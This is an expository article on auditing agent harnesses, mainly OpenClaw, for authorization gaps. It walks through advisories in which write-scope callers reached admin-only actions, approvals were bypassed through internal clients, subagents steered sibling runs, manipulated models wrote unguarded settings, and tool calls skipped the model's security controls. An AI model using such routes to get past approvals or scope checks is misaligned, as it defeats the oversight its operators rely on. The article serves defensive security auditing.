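# Auditing agent harnesses for inconsistent authorization across parallel code paths

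## How an agent harness decides who may do what

A language model produces only text. The agent harness is the software that reads this text, works out which action it describes, such as sending an email, editing a file or running a program, and carries it out. It receives requests from people and programs, passes them to the model, dispatches the model's tool calls (structured requests to run a named function with particular arguments) and enforces permissions along the way. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a harness on a personal computer as a privileged program. It can access the shell, the files and the stored passwords, and each of its components runs with all of those privileges, so no internal barrier limits the damage from a faulty component.

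OpenClaw is an unusually well documented case. It is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw by mid-April 2026, less than six months after its first release. An advisory is a public notice that describes a security flaw, the versions it affects and the fix.

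### The parts of OpenClaw

Suwansathit and colleagues identify four main subsystems in OpenClaw, each of which makes trust decisions. Channel adapters connect OpenClaw to messaging services such as Telegram, Discord and Slack. Each adapter receives messages, checks the sender against a list of permitted people and passes the message to the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the Gateway as a single long-running process to which the command-line tool, the web dashboard and the user's other devices also connect.

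The agent runtime assembles the prompt, calls the model and handles the model's tool calls. It carries out some of them itself, such as reading a file, and forwards others through the Gateway to the local execution process, which runs on the user's machine and can execute shell commands. OpenClaw uses the term "node" for a machine or device that offers its abilities to the Gateway in this way.

### From a message to an effect

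Suppose a member of a small team writes to the agent on Telegram and asks it to run the project's test suite.

The Telegram adapter first checks whether the sender may trigger the agent. Under the default policy in OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, a stranger who writes privately gets a pairing code, and the bot ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. The owner can instead admit only people on a fixed list, open the bot to anyone, or switch private messages off. Group chats have their own lists. The adapter also computes a session key, a label that identifies the message's conversation. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns against treating this key as a credential, because it is used to route messages and doesn't establish what the sender is allowed to do.

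The harness then chooses what will process the message. If the message is a slash command, a handler (the code that carries out one command, event or request) can act on it directly, without a model. OpenClaw accepts slash commands only from authorized senders. But unless the owner sets a separate list for commands, the channel's own list determines who is authorized, so if a channel is open to everyone, its commands are too.

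The request to run the tests is ordinary prose, so it goes to the model. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the runtime gathers the context and calls the model, which in this case returns a tool call. The harness has already limited which tools the model can see, and it can now evaluate this particular call. It compares the arguments with the tool's schema, which catches malformed calls but doesn't determine whether a call is permitted. Plugins can also register a `before_tool_call` hook that blocks the call. If one hook blocks it, that decision is final, whatever the other hooks return. OpenClaw specifies that a hook cannot grant anything that other policies forbid.

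Running a test suite requires a shell command, so the call goes on to the local execution process, the last place where it can be stopped. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs there only if the policy and the list of permitted commands both allow it and, where the settings require it, a human reviewer approves it. By default, however, the policy for commands on the host itself allows everything without prompting anyone. OpenClaw is designed for a single trusted operator, and running commands without a prompt is intended behaviour. A default installation therefore has to rely on the earlier checks for most of its protection.

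Many requests never reach those checks. The command-line tool and the web dashboard connect directly to the Gateway, where they authenticate with a token, a password or a paired device, and no channel adapter compares them with its list of senders. A slash command that writes to a settings file makes no tool call, so a hook on tool calls cannot block it. A route is any way a request can reach an action, and two routes to the same action may go through entirely different checks.

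### Authentication, authorization and scopes

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting that party access to certain information. A system that has identified someone by password still has to check whether that person may change the list of administrators.

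OpenClaw uses scopes, which are named levels of permission attached to a caller, to authorize programs that connect to the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists ten, and two matter most here. `operator.write` covers everyday actions that change something: sending messages, invoking tools and relaying ordinary commands to a node. `operator.admin` includes every other operator scope, and a caller needs it to change configuration, install updates or grant high-risk approvals. An earlier version of the document listed only six scopes, and each one added since then is another distinction that handlers must implement correctly.

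Every method that a client can call on the Gateway has a minimum scope, which the Gateway checks before the request reaches a handler. However, some requests need more than the method's minimum scope. For example, `chat.send`, which delivers a chat message, needs only `operator.write`, but if the message is the command `/config set`, which rewrites configuration, OpenClaw also requires `operator.admin`. Sometimes the Gateway can determine the required scope from the request's parameters before dispatching it. For instance, `node.invoke` needs `operator.write` for ordinary commands to a node and `operator.admin` for a few sensitive ones, such as listing the node's folders. When the Gateway doesn't make this distinction before dispatch, a developer must add the second check to the handler.

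OpenClaw describes scopes as guardrails among people who already trust one another, and says anyone who needs protection from a hostile user should run a separate Gateway. A missing scope check is therefore less serious, but not harmless. It can let a caller with `operator.write` perform an administrator's action, which breaks the project's own rules. Many public advisories report this problem.

### Complete mediation and the confused deputy

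Such a flaw violates an old principle that Saltzer and Schroeder named complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it depends on a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of programs that remember the result of an earlier check, because the caller's rights may have changed since.

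Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In a harness, several code paths often lead to the same object, and each is a door that needs a guard. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's code enforces trust separately in each layer and at each call site, with no unified boundary, so a new path is checked only if its author remembers to add the check. A missing check can go unnoticed in daily use because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, people doing their normal work do not try improper access paths. They concluded that someone has to inspect protection code line by line, and that the code should be short.

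Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of how a privileged program can do harm on behalf of someone with fewer rights. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, the compiler had permission to write to its own system directory so it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

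The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, not the user's. Hardy argued that the compiler ran with both its own authority and its user's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission for its statistics. Hardy preferred to solve the problem with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A user who names an output file must then also supply the authority to write there.

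A harness is in much the same position as that compiler. It can rewrite its own configuration, and it acts for callers who are not allowed to. If a handler saves a setting for a caller without checking the caller's scope, the operating system allows the write because the harness itself has permission to write the file.

The model is a second deputy, because text in a web page or message can induce it to make calls its owner never wanted. OpenClaw's trust model is based on the assumption that someone will manage to manipulate the model, so it first limits who may talk to the bot and then where the bot may act. A missing check in a handler is a separate problem, and probably a more tractable one, because the flaw is in the source code whatever the model does.

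### How to read an advisory

OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, is a typical example. It concerns OpenClaw's chat command `/allowlist`, whose handler could change the list of people allowed to reach the bot without rechecking the calling client's scope. A client with `operator.write` could therefore make a change that the direct configuration method reserves for `operator.admin`. Version 2026.3.24 contains the fix. GitLab's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026), dated eleven days earlier, appears to describe the same flaw. One flaw often has both a CVE number, from a worldwide catalogue, and a GHSA number, from GitHub, which hosts OpenClaw's code.

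The flaw has a severity score of 7.1 out of 10, rated High, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The abbreviations beside the score record the judgments behind it. An attacker can work over the network (AV:N), needs only low privileges (PR:L) and no action from another user (UI:N), and can do serious damage to the integrity of the system's data (VI:H) but none to its confidentiality or availability.

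Severity scores are a poor filter for this kind of flaw. OSV's *GHSA-767m-xrhc-fxm7* (2026) also describes `operator.write` reaching administrator-level changes, this time to Telegram settings and scheduled jobs, yet it scores 2.3, or Low. Only two entries in the string differ, because the scorer rated the damage to integrity low instead of high and judged that an attack depends on some condition already holding at the target. OpenClaw's maintainers called the severity medium in the same record. A reader who skipped low scores would also miss OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026), also known as CVE-2026-42429, which scores 2.0 and describes a plugin route that could turn a read-only request into one with write permission.

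Advisories also carry a weakness class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of flaw types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. CWE-862, missing authorization, covers products that don't check authorization when someone tries to access a resource or perform an action. CWE-863, incorrect authorization, covers products that check it incorrectly, according to the official wording reproduced in Glexia's *CWE-862*. GCVE's *Missing Authorization* lists CWE-862 under the broader class CWE-285, improper authorization, and marks CWE-862 as often found in AI and machine-learning technology.

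CWE-862 and CWE-863 can be hard to tell apart in a harness. The `/allowlist` handler checked, according to GitLab, that the sender was allowed to use commands, but it did not check scope. Cataloguers might reasonably file that as either a missing check or an incorrect one, so a search for such flaws should cover all three CWE numbers.

### Two sibling handlers

In a minimal hypothetical example, a harness has one chat command that sets the bot's greeting and another that adds a person to the list of people the bot obeys. Anyone with write permission can send either command. Both handlers change the same settings file, so they are siblings, meaning that they do similar work on the same resource and should require comparable permission.

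```
set_greeting(caller, text):
    require(caller, "admin")
    settings.greeting = text
    save(settings)

add_trusted_person(caller, person):
    settings.trusted.append(person)
    save(settings)
```

A caller with only write permission cannot change the greeting but can add anyone to the trusted list. An administrator could use both commands every day without noticing this difference. The trusted-list handler does not look wrong in isolation either, because the permission check might be in the code that dispatches commands. The greeting handler suggests that the check is missing, since it requires an administrator for even a cosmetic change to the same file.

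## Why some actions are checked and more powerful ones are not

In most of the published OpenClaw cases, the missing check on a powerful action appears to have been an oversight. Someone chose a check for one piece of code, and nothing in the project required anyone to compare it with similar code elsewhere. A smaller number of gaps began as deliberate conveniences.

### The evidence from 470 advisories

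Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit that ended on 16 February produced 73 of them, another 150 followed by the end of that month, and 247 more came by mid-April. The researchers classified the flaws by attack surface, the interface at which an attacker meets the system, and identified the stages of an attack at which each surface is useful. For some flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix.

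The paper has two sets of counts, one from a February snapshot of 190 advisories and one from the full set in April.

| Attack surface | February (190) | April (470) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 |
| Channel input | 35 | 119 |
| Exec policy (rules on which shell commands may run) | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 |
| Plugin and skill distribution | 7 | 28 |
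| Agent context window | 5 | 11 |
| Host system, model provider, other agents | 0 | 6 |

In February the exec policy had the most advisories. By April the Gateway and the channels had overtaken it, and together they made up just over half the total. These are the two places where OpenClaw must first establish who is making a request. The Gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. The paper's detailed discussion of each surface still uses the February numbers, so its breakdown of channel flaws, for instance, covers 35 advisories rather than 119.

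The study's main finding is that OpenClaw enforces trust separately at each call site (the line where one piece of code calls another), and three flaws around the Gateway show the consequences. The code for outgoing messages accepted a Gateway address from untrusted callers. The agent's own tools also accepted such an address, assuming it would be safe. And `node.invoke`, which relays commands to a node, let anyone who could run a command through it also rewrite the rules on which commands need approval. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that each assumption was reasonable on its own in a setting without attackers. Together, the assumptions left a path from the model's output to the host's shell, because no single piece of code checked the whole request.

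In the `node.invoke` flaw, running a command was subject to an approval policy, but changing that policy, a more powerful action, required no more authority than running a command. The maintainers fixed the flaw by removing the approval rules from the commands that `node.invoke` relays and adding an explicit refusal to its handler.

The counts show where the flaws were, but not why they arose. The finding about call sites is strong evidence of how OpenClaw's code was organised. But it comes from close reading of selected patches, and the study has no comparison project with a central boundary, so the study doesn't show how many of the 470 flaws that organisation explains.

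### Causes that the record documents

The simplest cause is that a command lacks a permission check that similar commands have. GitLab's *GHSA-3w6x-gv34-mqpf* (2026) reports that some of OpenClaw's `/acp` chat commands, those that change how the system runs rather than only read information, didn't require `operator.admin`. GitLab's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026) records the same omission in `/allowlist` and lists the `/acp` advisory and an earlier one about `/config`, so at least three related commands needed separate reports.

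The project seems to have added gates one command at a time, with no list of the commands that still needed one. The last of these commands was already in a January release, and some of the others were gated only after someone reported them. Its missing gate may therefore not be an oversight by the developer who added the command.

The channel adapters had a similar problem on a larger scale. Developers wrote each one separately, following the conventions of its platform, and the adapters shared no code for identifying a sender or verifying that a message came from the platform. Of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot, 13 arose because an adapter compared its list of permitted people with a name the sender could change. For example, Nextcloud Talk gives each user a permanent ID and an editable display name, and OpenClaw accepted a match on either. The fix removed display names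 from the comparison. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function, audited once, would have prevented all 13. That seems right, although separate development better explains why the project had to fix the mistake so many times than why so many developers made it.

Some checks depend on how a request arrives when they should depend on what it does. This let `/allowlist`, sent through `chat.send`, make a change that only administrators could make through the direct route, according to GitLab.

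A later flaw shows that adding a gate to the command may not be enough. According to CraftedSignal's *OpenClaw Scoped Chat Route Inheritance Could Bypass Admin Command Scope Gates* (2026), a `chat.send` request could inherit an external route, and OpenClaw then treated its command as coming from an outside channel. The caller still had only its lower Gateway scopes, but the gate that should have checked them against the command did not block it. This account is a threat feed's summary, so the details deserve some caution. If it is accurate, the problem was still appearing in July, months after the first repairs.

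Authorization can also fail when a harness calls its own methods, because it often does so with more authority than the person it is acting for, as in Hardy's confused deputy. The method `exec.approval.resolve`, which approves or rejects a pending shell command, requires the scope `operator.approvals` when a client calls it directly. GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) describes how the chat command `/approve` reached the same method through a privileged internal client, so the sender needed only `operator.write`. The method's scope requirement was correct, but it was applied to the internal client instead of the sender.

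OpenClaw also lost track of the original caller when one agent session sent a message to another. It stored the message under the role "user", with no record that it came from another session, so the model and the code that builds its memory both treated it as a user's instruction. The maintainers kept the role because model providers expect it, but added a separate label that shows whether a message came from an external user, another session or the internal system.

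In other cases the developers knew about the exception and meant it to be helpful. The adapter for Twilio, a telephone and messaging service, had an option that skipped signature verification for certain local connections. Its documentation called this "less secure", which understated the risk, because the signature is what shows that a request comes from Twilio. Matching people by name was also deliberate. OpenClaw's test suite included a test that Telegram users could get in by username. After the fix, the same test checks that OpenClaw blocks this.

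Such exceptions are awkward to remove once people depend on them. Owners had filled their Telegram lists with usernames, so the maintainers also wrote a repair tool that looks up each username and replaces it with a numeric ID. The problem also occurs outside OpenClaw. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) cites an August 2025 advisory for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose default allowlist permitted unauthorized file reading and network transfers. Version 1.0.4 corrected the allowlist.

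Finally, developers often write permissions that cover which tools an agent may call but not which arguments it may pass. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes capability gating, which decides in advance which tools an agent can see or call, from per-call authorization, which decides whether a particular call is allowed given its arguments and caller. An agent may need to issue refunds, for example, but per-call authorization must still decide how much it may refund and to whom.

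OpenClaw's sandbox code for starting a container passed settings to Docker, the program that runs containers, without checking them. Some of those settings could undo the container's isolation, so an ordinary operation could become a very powerful one through its arguments. The fix added 691 lines, including a new module that rejects dangerous settings.

A permission can also remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, traces seventeen categories of work to four root causes, one of which is authorization that a system checks once and then trusts forever. One of its examples is a plugin that keeps its permission indefinitely after a user approves it once. Everything the plugin does afterwards relies on that approval, including actions the user never considered.

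### Causes that the sources only suggest

The most obvious possible explanation is the speed of development. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASTELD* that community development moved faster than OpenClaw could establish security governance. The project grew from one contributor to more than 1,800 by late April 2026, and in its early months it had no steering committee or security response team. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the repository had received more than 80,000 commits, or recorded changes, by 26 August. That is nearly 300 a day since the project began, too many for any one person to remember which checks every similar handler has.

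This is plausible, but neither source tests it. Testing it would require comparing code from busy and quiet periods, or OpenClaw with a slower project of similar design, to see whether missing gates were more common when development was faster.

The individual cases also suggest that powerful actions go unchecked because they share a method with ordinary ones. `chat.send` and `node.invoke` each handle many different requests under a minimum scope that suits the ordinary ones, so the dangerous ones depend on a second check. An action with its own method gets a suitable scope when someone registers the method. None of the studies counts how many flaws fit this description, so this explanation is an interpretation of a few cases.

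### Are powerful actions really the ones left open?

Some of the actions that lack a proper check are powerful, but the record also contains minor ones. The `node.invoke` flaw exposed two commands, one that changed approval rules and one that only read them, and the fix removed both. A reviewer who looked only for powerful commands with weak checks would have found the first and might have left the second exposed.

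None of the large studies reports which kind of gap is more common. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted advisories by surface and stage of attack. Zhang and colleagues recorded the weakness class and severity of each of the 446 OpenClaw advisories in their benchmark. To count the gaps in each direction, a researcher would have to identify the sibling handlers for every flaw and note which scope each handler required at the time.

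Severity ratings are a poor substitute for that count. About two thirds of the advisories in the benchmark are rated medium or low, but a flaw with a low rating can still give administrator-level access, as the one that exposed Telegram settings and scheduled jobs did.

Advisories are also a biased sample. A missing check is worth reporting when the action is powerful, but often not when it is harmless, and powerful actions that have the right check produce no advisory. The advisories can show that the inversion has happened repeatedly in OpenClaw, but not what share of its powerful actions lacked a check.

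### The effect of heavy scrutiny

OpenClaw has received far more attention than most software. By its own account, it received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or more than 80 a week. For comparison, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

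OpenClaw's maintainers closed more vulnerability reports as invalid (746) than they published (535). They published only 14 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Many of the invalid reports described intended behaviour, such as the agent's ability to run commands. OpenClaw's founder wrote that every CVE against the project is "a career trophy", which gives researchers a reason to look there first.

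A few researchers can also shape the advisory record. AISLE, a security firm, says it accounts for roughly one in five OpenClaw advisories. Someone who finds one missing scope check will naturally look for the same omission in neighbouring commands, and the `/allowlist` advisory recommends doing so. This is good practice, but it means the share of authorization flaws in the record partly reflects what people searched for.

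Even the number of reported flaws in OpenClaw depends on the list used. Li and colleagues cite public trackers with just over 100 advisories and 10 CVEs by April 2026, while Suwansathit and colleagues had 470 advisories by the middle of that month. IBM reports that OpenClaw's disclosures were arriving faster than the CVE process could number them, so many flaws had no CVE identifier. If OpenClaw's total is several times another project's, that does not mean its code is that many times worse.

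Evidence from outside the advisories supports the view that access control is a particular weakness here. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), Akhond, Khatun and Uddin examined 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and 162 Reddit posts. They identified 521 instances of known weakness types. The largest group, with 184, concerned access, while 87 were injection flaws, in which a program treats hostile text as an instruction. However, the access group is broad, including owners who left a Gateway exposed to the internet as well as handlers with missing checks, and the researchers did not confirm that each reported problem was exploitable.

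*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories for language-model software packages and found that injection flaws were the largest group. In Zhang and colleagues' OpenClaw benchmark, the most common class was incorrect authorization (77 of 446). The difference probably has something to do with what the software is for. A library that one developer imports into one program may have no separate callers to authorize, whereas OpenClaw must keep channels, devices, plugins and ten operator scopes consistent.

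### Whether other frameworks have the same problem

Several 2026 studies looked for authorization in other agent software. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are frameworks for building agents, and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They asked what would happen if an attacker controlled everything the model wrote, and considered four threats:

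- an agent misusing authority it legitimately holds
- someone stealing and reusing a credential
- an agent exceeding the permissions its task requires
- a compromised sub-agent with overly broad permissions

The paper tested LangGraph by running a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of the model, CrewAI and AutoGen by reading the code that executes tools, and MCP by analysing its specification. The three frameworks stopped none of the four threats by default and met none of the paper's eight requirements, which include narrowing permissions at each handover and making authorization decisions outside the model. MCP partly addressed theft by tying each token to a particular server and supporting tokens that expire quickly, but it left the other three threats open.

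Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, and they wrote the requirements themselves. Their scoring of MCP is also inconsistent, since one table lists partial support for revoking permissions and another lists none. But their main result for LangGraph has independent support. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three limited which tools an agent could call, but by default none checked whether the argument values were authorized. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out an unauthorized change to a payout account because the tool existed and the call was well formed.

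These frameworks aren't presented as authorization systems, and they leave authorization decisions to the developers who build on them. OpenClaw has scopes but applies them unevenly, whereas LangGraph has nothing comparable by default. A developer may then add a check to one tool in the finished application and overlook the next, but an audit of the framework alone would not find that inconsistency.

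Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, tested OpenClaw alongside LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen. They ran twelve experiments, all with gpt-4o-mini, and counted an attack as successful only if its unauthorized effect occurred. Two concerned false information in an agent's memory, a separate problem from authorization.

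All four systems let an agent with permission only to summarise a report use other available tools to read a secret file. They also failed when a file reference changed after approval, because none of them checked the reference again when reading the file. In another experiment, a component with no file access passed decoded text to a component that could create files. Three systems created the unauthorized file, and LangChain created one with the wrong name because of a decoding error.

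The same systems did much better with an explicit check in the right place. All four disclosed the secret when one agent passed on a request to read a protected file and nothing verified its authority to do so, but none did when there was a check before the handover. Forged claims that a reviewer had approved an action gave the same result. In one test, LangChain's model accepted malicious shell instructions, but an approval step stopped the commands before they reached the machine.

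The researchers built these configurations themselves, and some of the protections that worked were their own application code, so the results are not a ranking of the frameworks. A stronger model than gpt-4o-mini might have refused more of the malicious requests, but the check would still be missing.

Tools that seem acceptable alone can be a problem in combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) scanned 10,121 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, and reported 27,123 findings. It examined a sample of 150 and confirmed 124 in a sandbox. In one case study, a tool that could write files and another that could execute them together got around a restriction. A reviewer who compared the permissions of individual tools could miss this.

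OpenClaw is not the only harness that lacks a single place where every request is checked. The narrower problem, in which one handler requires an administrator and a more powerful sibling does not, is best documented in OpenClaw, possibly because OpenClaw defines its scopes publicly and publishes so many advisories. None of these audits compared sibling handlers within another harness, so they don't show how common the mismatch is elsewhere.

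## Listing every route to an action

To audit a harness for inconsistent authorization, the reviewer first chooses the actions that could do the most damage, such as changing configuration or scheduling jobs, and lists every route by which the harness can carry out each one. For each route, the reviewer records where the harness checks the caller, whose permissions it checks and what it requires. This is slow because the routes to one action may be in different files, and a handler may pass a request to other code that has its own rules or none.

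OpenClaw's advisories are useful for building the inventory because they usually identify both a rule and the route that didn't enforce it. They can also help in choosing the inventory's columns.

### Three routes to a session reset

Resetting a session, which starts a conversation afresh, is an administrator's action in OpenClaw. The direct method, `sessions.reset`, requires `operator.admin`. In less than three weeks in spring 2026, three advisories reported that callers with only `operator.write` could get the same result in other ways. A small inventory for this one action would have looked like this:

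| Route to a session reset | Scope that was enough | Release with a fix |
|---|---|---|
| `sessions.reset`, the direct method | `operator.admin` | none needed |
| `agent`, which starts an agent run | `operator.write` | 2026.3.11, then 2026.3.23 |
| `chat.send`, for chat messages | `operator.write` | 2026.3.28 |

GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-jf6w-m8jw-jfxc* (2026), dated 13 March, describes a flaw in the `agent` method. According to PT Security's *PT-2026-27154*, the flaw affected releases up to 2026.3.8, which checked scopes only on the method that the client called by name. A client with the `operator.write` scope could call `agent`, which then ran the administrators' reset logic without another check. Release 2026.3.11 moved that logic into a shared service, and resets requested from within a conversation no longer went through `sessions.reset`, which stayed reserved for administrators.

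That did not close the route. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wq58-2pvg-5h4f* (2026) reports that before release 2026.3.23, a caller with `operator.write` could still reach the reset function through `agent`. This time the maintainers added the missing check, so `agent` now refuses a reset unless the caller has `operator.admin`, and a regression test covers the refusal. The maintainers may at first have regarded a reset from within a conversation as an ordinary action and later changed their minds, but neither advisory explains this.

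The GitLab Advisory Database published *OpenClaw Gateway operator.write can reach admin-only session reset via chat.send /reset* (2026) six days after the second advisory. In this case, OpenClaw had relied on the sender's permission to use chat commands.

A reviewer who read only the code for `agent` would have found a scope check and might have moved on. Organising the inventory by action makes the mismatch easier to see, because `operator.admin` then appears directly above two entries for `operator.write`. To build this inventory, the reviewer can start from the function that performs the reset and list everything that calls it.

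### A list of methods is not a list of routes

OpenClaw has had something close to an inventory since February 2026. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* describes how some calls to the Gateway still used broad default scopes instead of the minimum scope for each method. Release 2026.2.19 introduced a single table that maps Gateway methods to scopes, and tests to ensure that every exposed core method stays classified. It also marked three tools as owner-only, including `cron`, which schedules jobs, and `gateway`, which lets an agent change the Gateway's configuration. A shared wrapper replaced the owner checks inside individual tools.

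The tests are probably the most valuable part of this repair, because without them the inventory goes out of date whenever someone adds a method. But the table only classifies methods, and a caller can also reach a tool indirectly through an agent run.

*OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes that route. In installations that issue tokens with limited scopes, a caller with `operator.write` could use the `gateway` and `cron` tools through an agent run, although the rule reserved both for the owner. The flaw affected releases up to 2026.2.26, so the February table had not prevented it. Release 2026.3.1 enforced the owner-only rule consistently during agent runs and tightened the classification of tools by scope.

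The severity string for this flaw indicates that an attacker needs no privileges, but the advisory's text describes authenticated callers with `operator.write`. Anyone building an inventory from old advisories should take the caller's permissions from the text.

Two more routes later turned out not to enforce the owner-only rule. OffSeq's *GHSA-rj6p-xmxr-qj4h* describes how, before release 2026.4.24, callers other than the owner could skip the rule through OpenClaw's MCP loopback, a connection the machine makes to itself to use tools. OffSeq's *GHSA-6fvr-66p3-3qj4* describes how, before release 2026.5.20, some automated agent runs that an outside program started with a hook token inherited the owner's authority over MCP tools. Counting the February repair, the maintainers had to fix enforcement of this rule at least four times in about three months.

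Lists that people maintain by hand also go out of date. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a guard in the `gateway` tool that used a hand-written list of settings the model was not allowed to change. OpenClaw gained new settings faster than anyone extended the list, so a manipulated model with access to the tool could change sensitive settings that the list omitted. An inventory kept in a spreadsheet would go stale in the same way, which is a good reason to generate as much of it as possible from the code and to have a test fail when an entry is missing.

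### Checks that run too early or not at all

An owner can restrict an agent to certain tools with the `toolsAllow` policy. VulnCheck, a threat-intelligence company, reports that the ClickClack agent-mode dispatch feature could bypass this policy. If an owner had enabled the feature and it was reachable, a less trusted caller could perform actions that should have required a stronger check. The flaw affected releases from 2026.5.10-beta.1 until 2026.6.5, which fixed it.

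Neither VulnCheck nor OSV's *CVE-2026-62209* (2026), dated 17 July, describes what the patch changed. An owner can confirm that an installation has the fixed release, but a reviewer of another harness learns little about the cause. This case has the least public information of the OpenClaw cases here.

In a more instructive case from April, OpenClaw filtered an agent's tools according to the owner's policy, then added some bundled tools to the filtered list. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) identifies these as MCP tools and LSP tools (LSP is the Language Server Protocol, which programming tools use to analyse source code). The filter worked correctly, but it didn't check the tools added later. Release 2026.4.20 fixed the problem. Agent-mode dispatch may have failed for a similar reason, though the public record doesn't establish this.

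An inventory entry that reads "tool policy applies" is therefore too vague. The reviewer needs to know at what point the harness applies the policy and whether later code can still change the tools, the arguments or the caller.

### Whose permissions the harness checks

A correctly placed check can still examine the wrong identity. OpenClaw's plugins can have their own web addresses for receiving webhooks, the automatic notifications that one online service sends to another. OpenClaw deliberately exempts these addresses from the Gateway's normal authentication because each plugin verifies its own webhooks.

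Release 2026.3.7 was the first affected by a flaw in a new component that let plugins work with subagents (agent runs that another run or program starts to do part of a job). The component called Gateway methods through an internal client that OpenClaw created. This client always had broad administrator scopes, so any scope check on those methods would have passed, regardless of who sent the original request.

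GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-xw77-45gv-p728* (2026) rates the flaw critical. An unauthenticated external request could trigger administrator-only actions, such as deleting sessions or reading their data. The code still required an administrator for these actions, but the plugin route attached a made-up administrator identity to the request.

Release 2026.3.11 fixed this by passing the real caller's identity where there was one. For routes that a plugin authenticates, OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): propagate real gateway client into plugin subagent runtime* substitutes a client with only `operator.write`, while routes that the Gateway authenticates can still have administrator scopes. This removed the worst consequence, but an unauthenticated request still received a scope that nobody had granted its sender. Vulners' *GHSA-MHGQ-XPFQ-6R66* records a later advisory about that scope, which was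 still present in release 2026.3.28. OpenClaw's maintainers considered the problem narrow and rated it medium severity.

Subagents had a related problem, though their identities were real. A sandboxed subagent was supposed to stay within its own session tree, which consisted of itself and any runs it had started. But when it asked to control another run, OpenClaw checked the request against the authority of the parent that had started the whole group. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), a subagent with few privileges could therefore redirect or stop a sibling run, and could make the sibling act under the sibling's broader tool policy.

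The old code prevented a subagent from targeting itself, so the developers had considered which targets to forbid, but apparently not siblings. The flaw affected releases up to 2026.3.8. In 2026.3.11, the maintainers removed the control tool by default from leaf subagents, those at the end of a chain. They also limited every other subagent to its own descendants and made OpenClaw reject requests to steer or stop any run outside that group.

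Sending a message to another run is similar to steering or stopping it, but it needed a separate fix. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-x2cm-hg9c-mf5w* (2026) says that release 2026.3.22 passed the requester's identity along this path too, and blocked the message unless the requester owned the target and had permission to control its children. If the reviewer of the first flaw had listed every action on another run and whose authority each one used, they would probably have found the third action along with the other two.

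Both cases show that the inventory needs a column that many reviewers might leave out. For each call between parts of a harness, this column should show whether the identity received is that of the original caller, a parent, or a synthetic client that the harness created.

### CoreBreak: approvals that were not tied to a call

A similar failure affected software from three large vendors in summer 2026. In each case, the harness ran a tool call without checking that the model had requested it or that a reviewer had approved it. Forkast News reports on the research under the name CoreBreak.

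In these flaws, the second route lacked evidence that an earlier step had taken place. Unlike in the OpenClaw cases, no route required a lower scope than another. Safety controls often attach to the model, which is a step on the normal route to a tool. A route that reaches the tool without going through the model can skip all of those controls.

#### AWS

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS cloud service that includes a managed agent harness. Normally, a user sends a message, the model decides whether to use a tool, and the harness dispatches the call. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that an authenticated user could get the harness to execute a configured tool without invoking the model, which also bypassed the associated security controls. The harness did not bind each tool request to the model that was supposed to have produced it.

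AWS added validation on its own servers that rejects tool requests supplied by a caller before they reach the loop that dispatches tools, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw affected the service before 31 July 2026. Its effects were limited to the tools configured on a given harness, so a customer who had granted few tools was less exposed.

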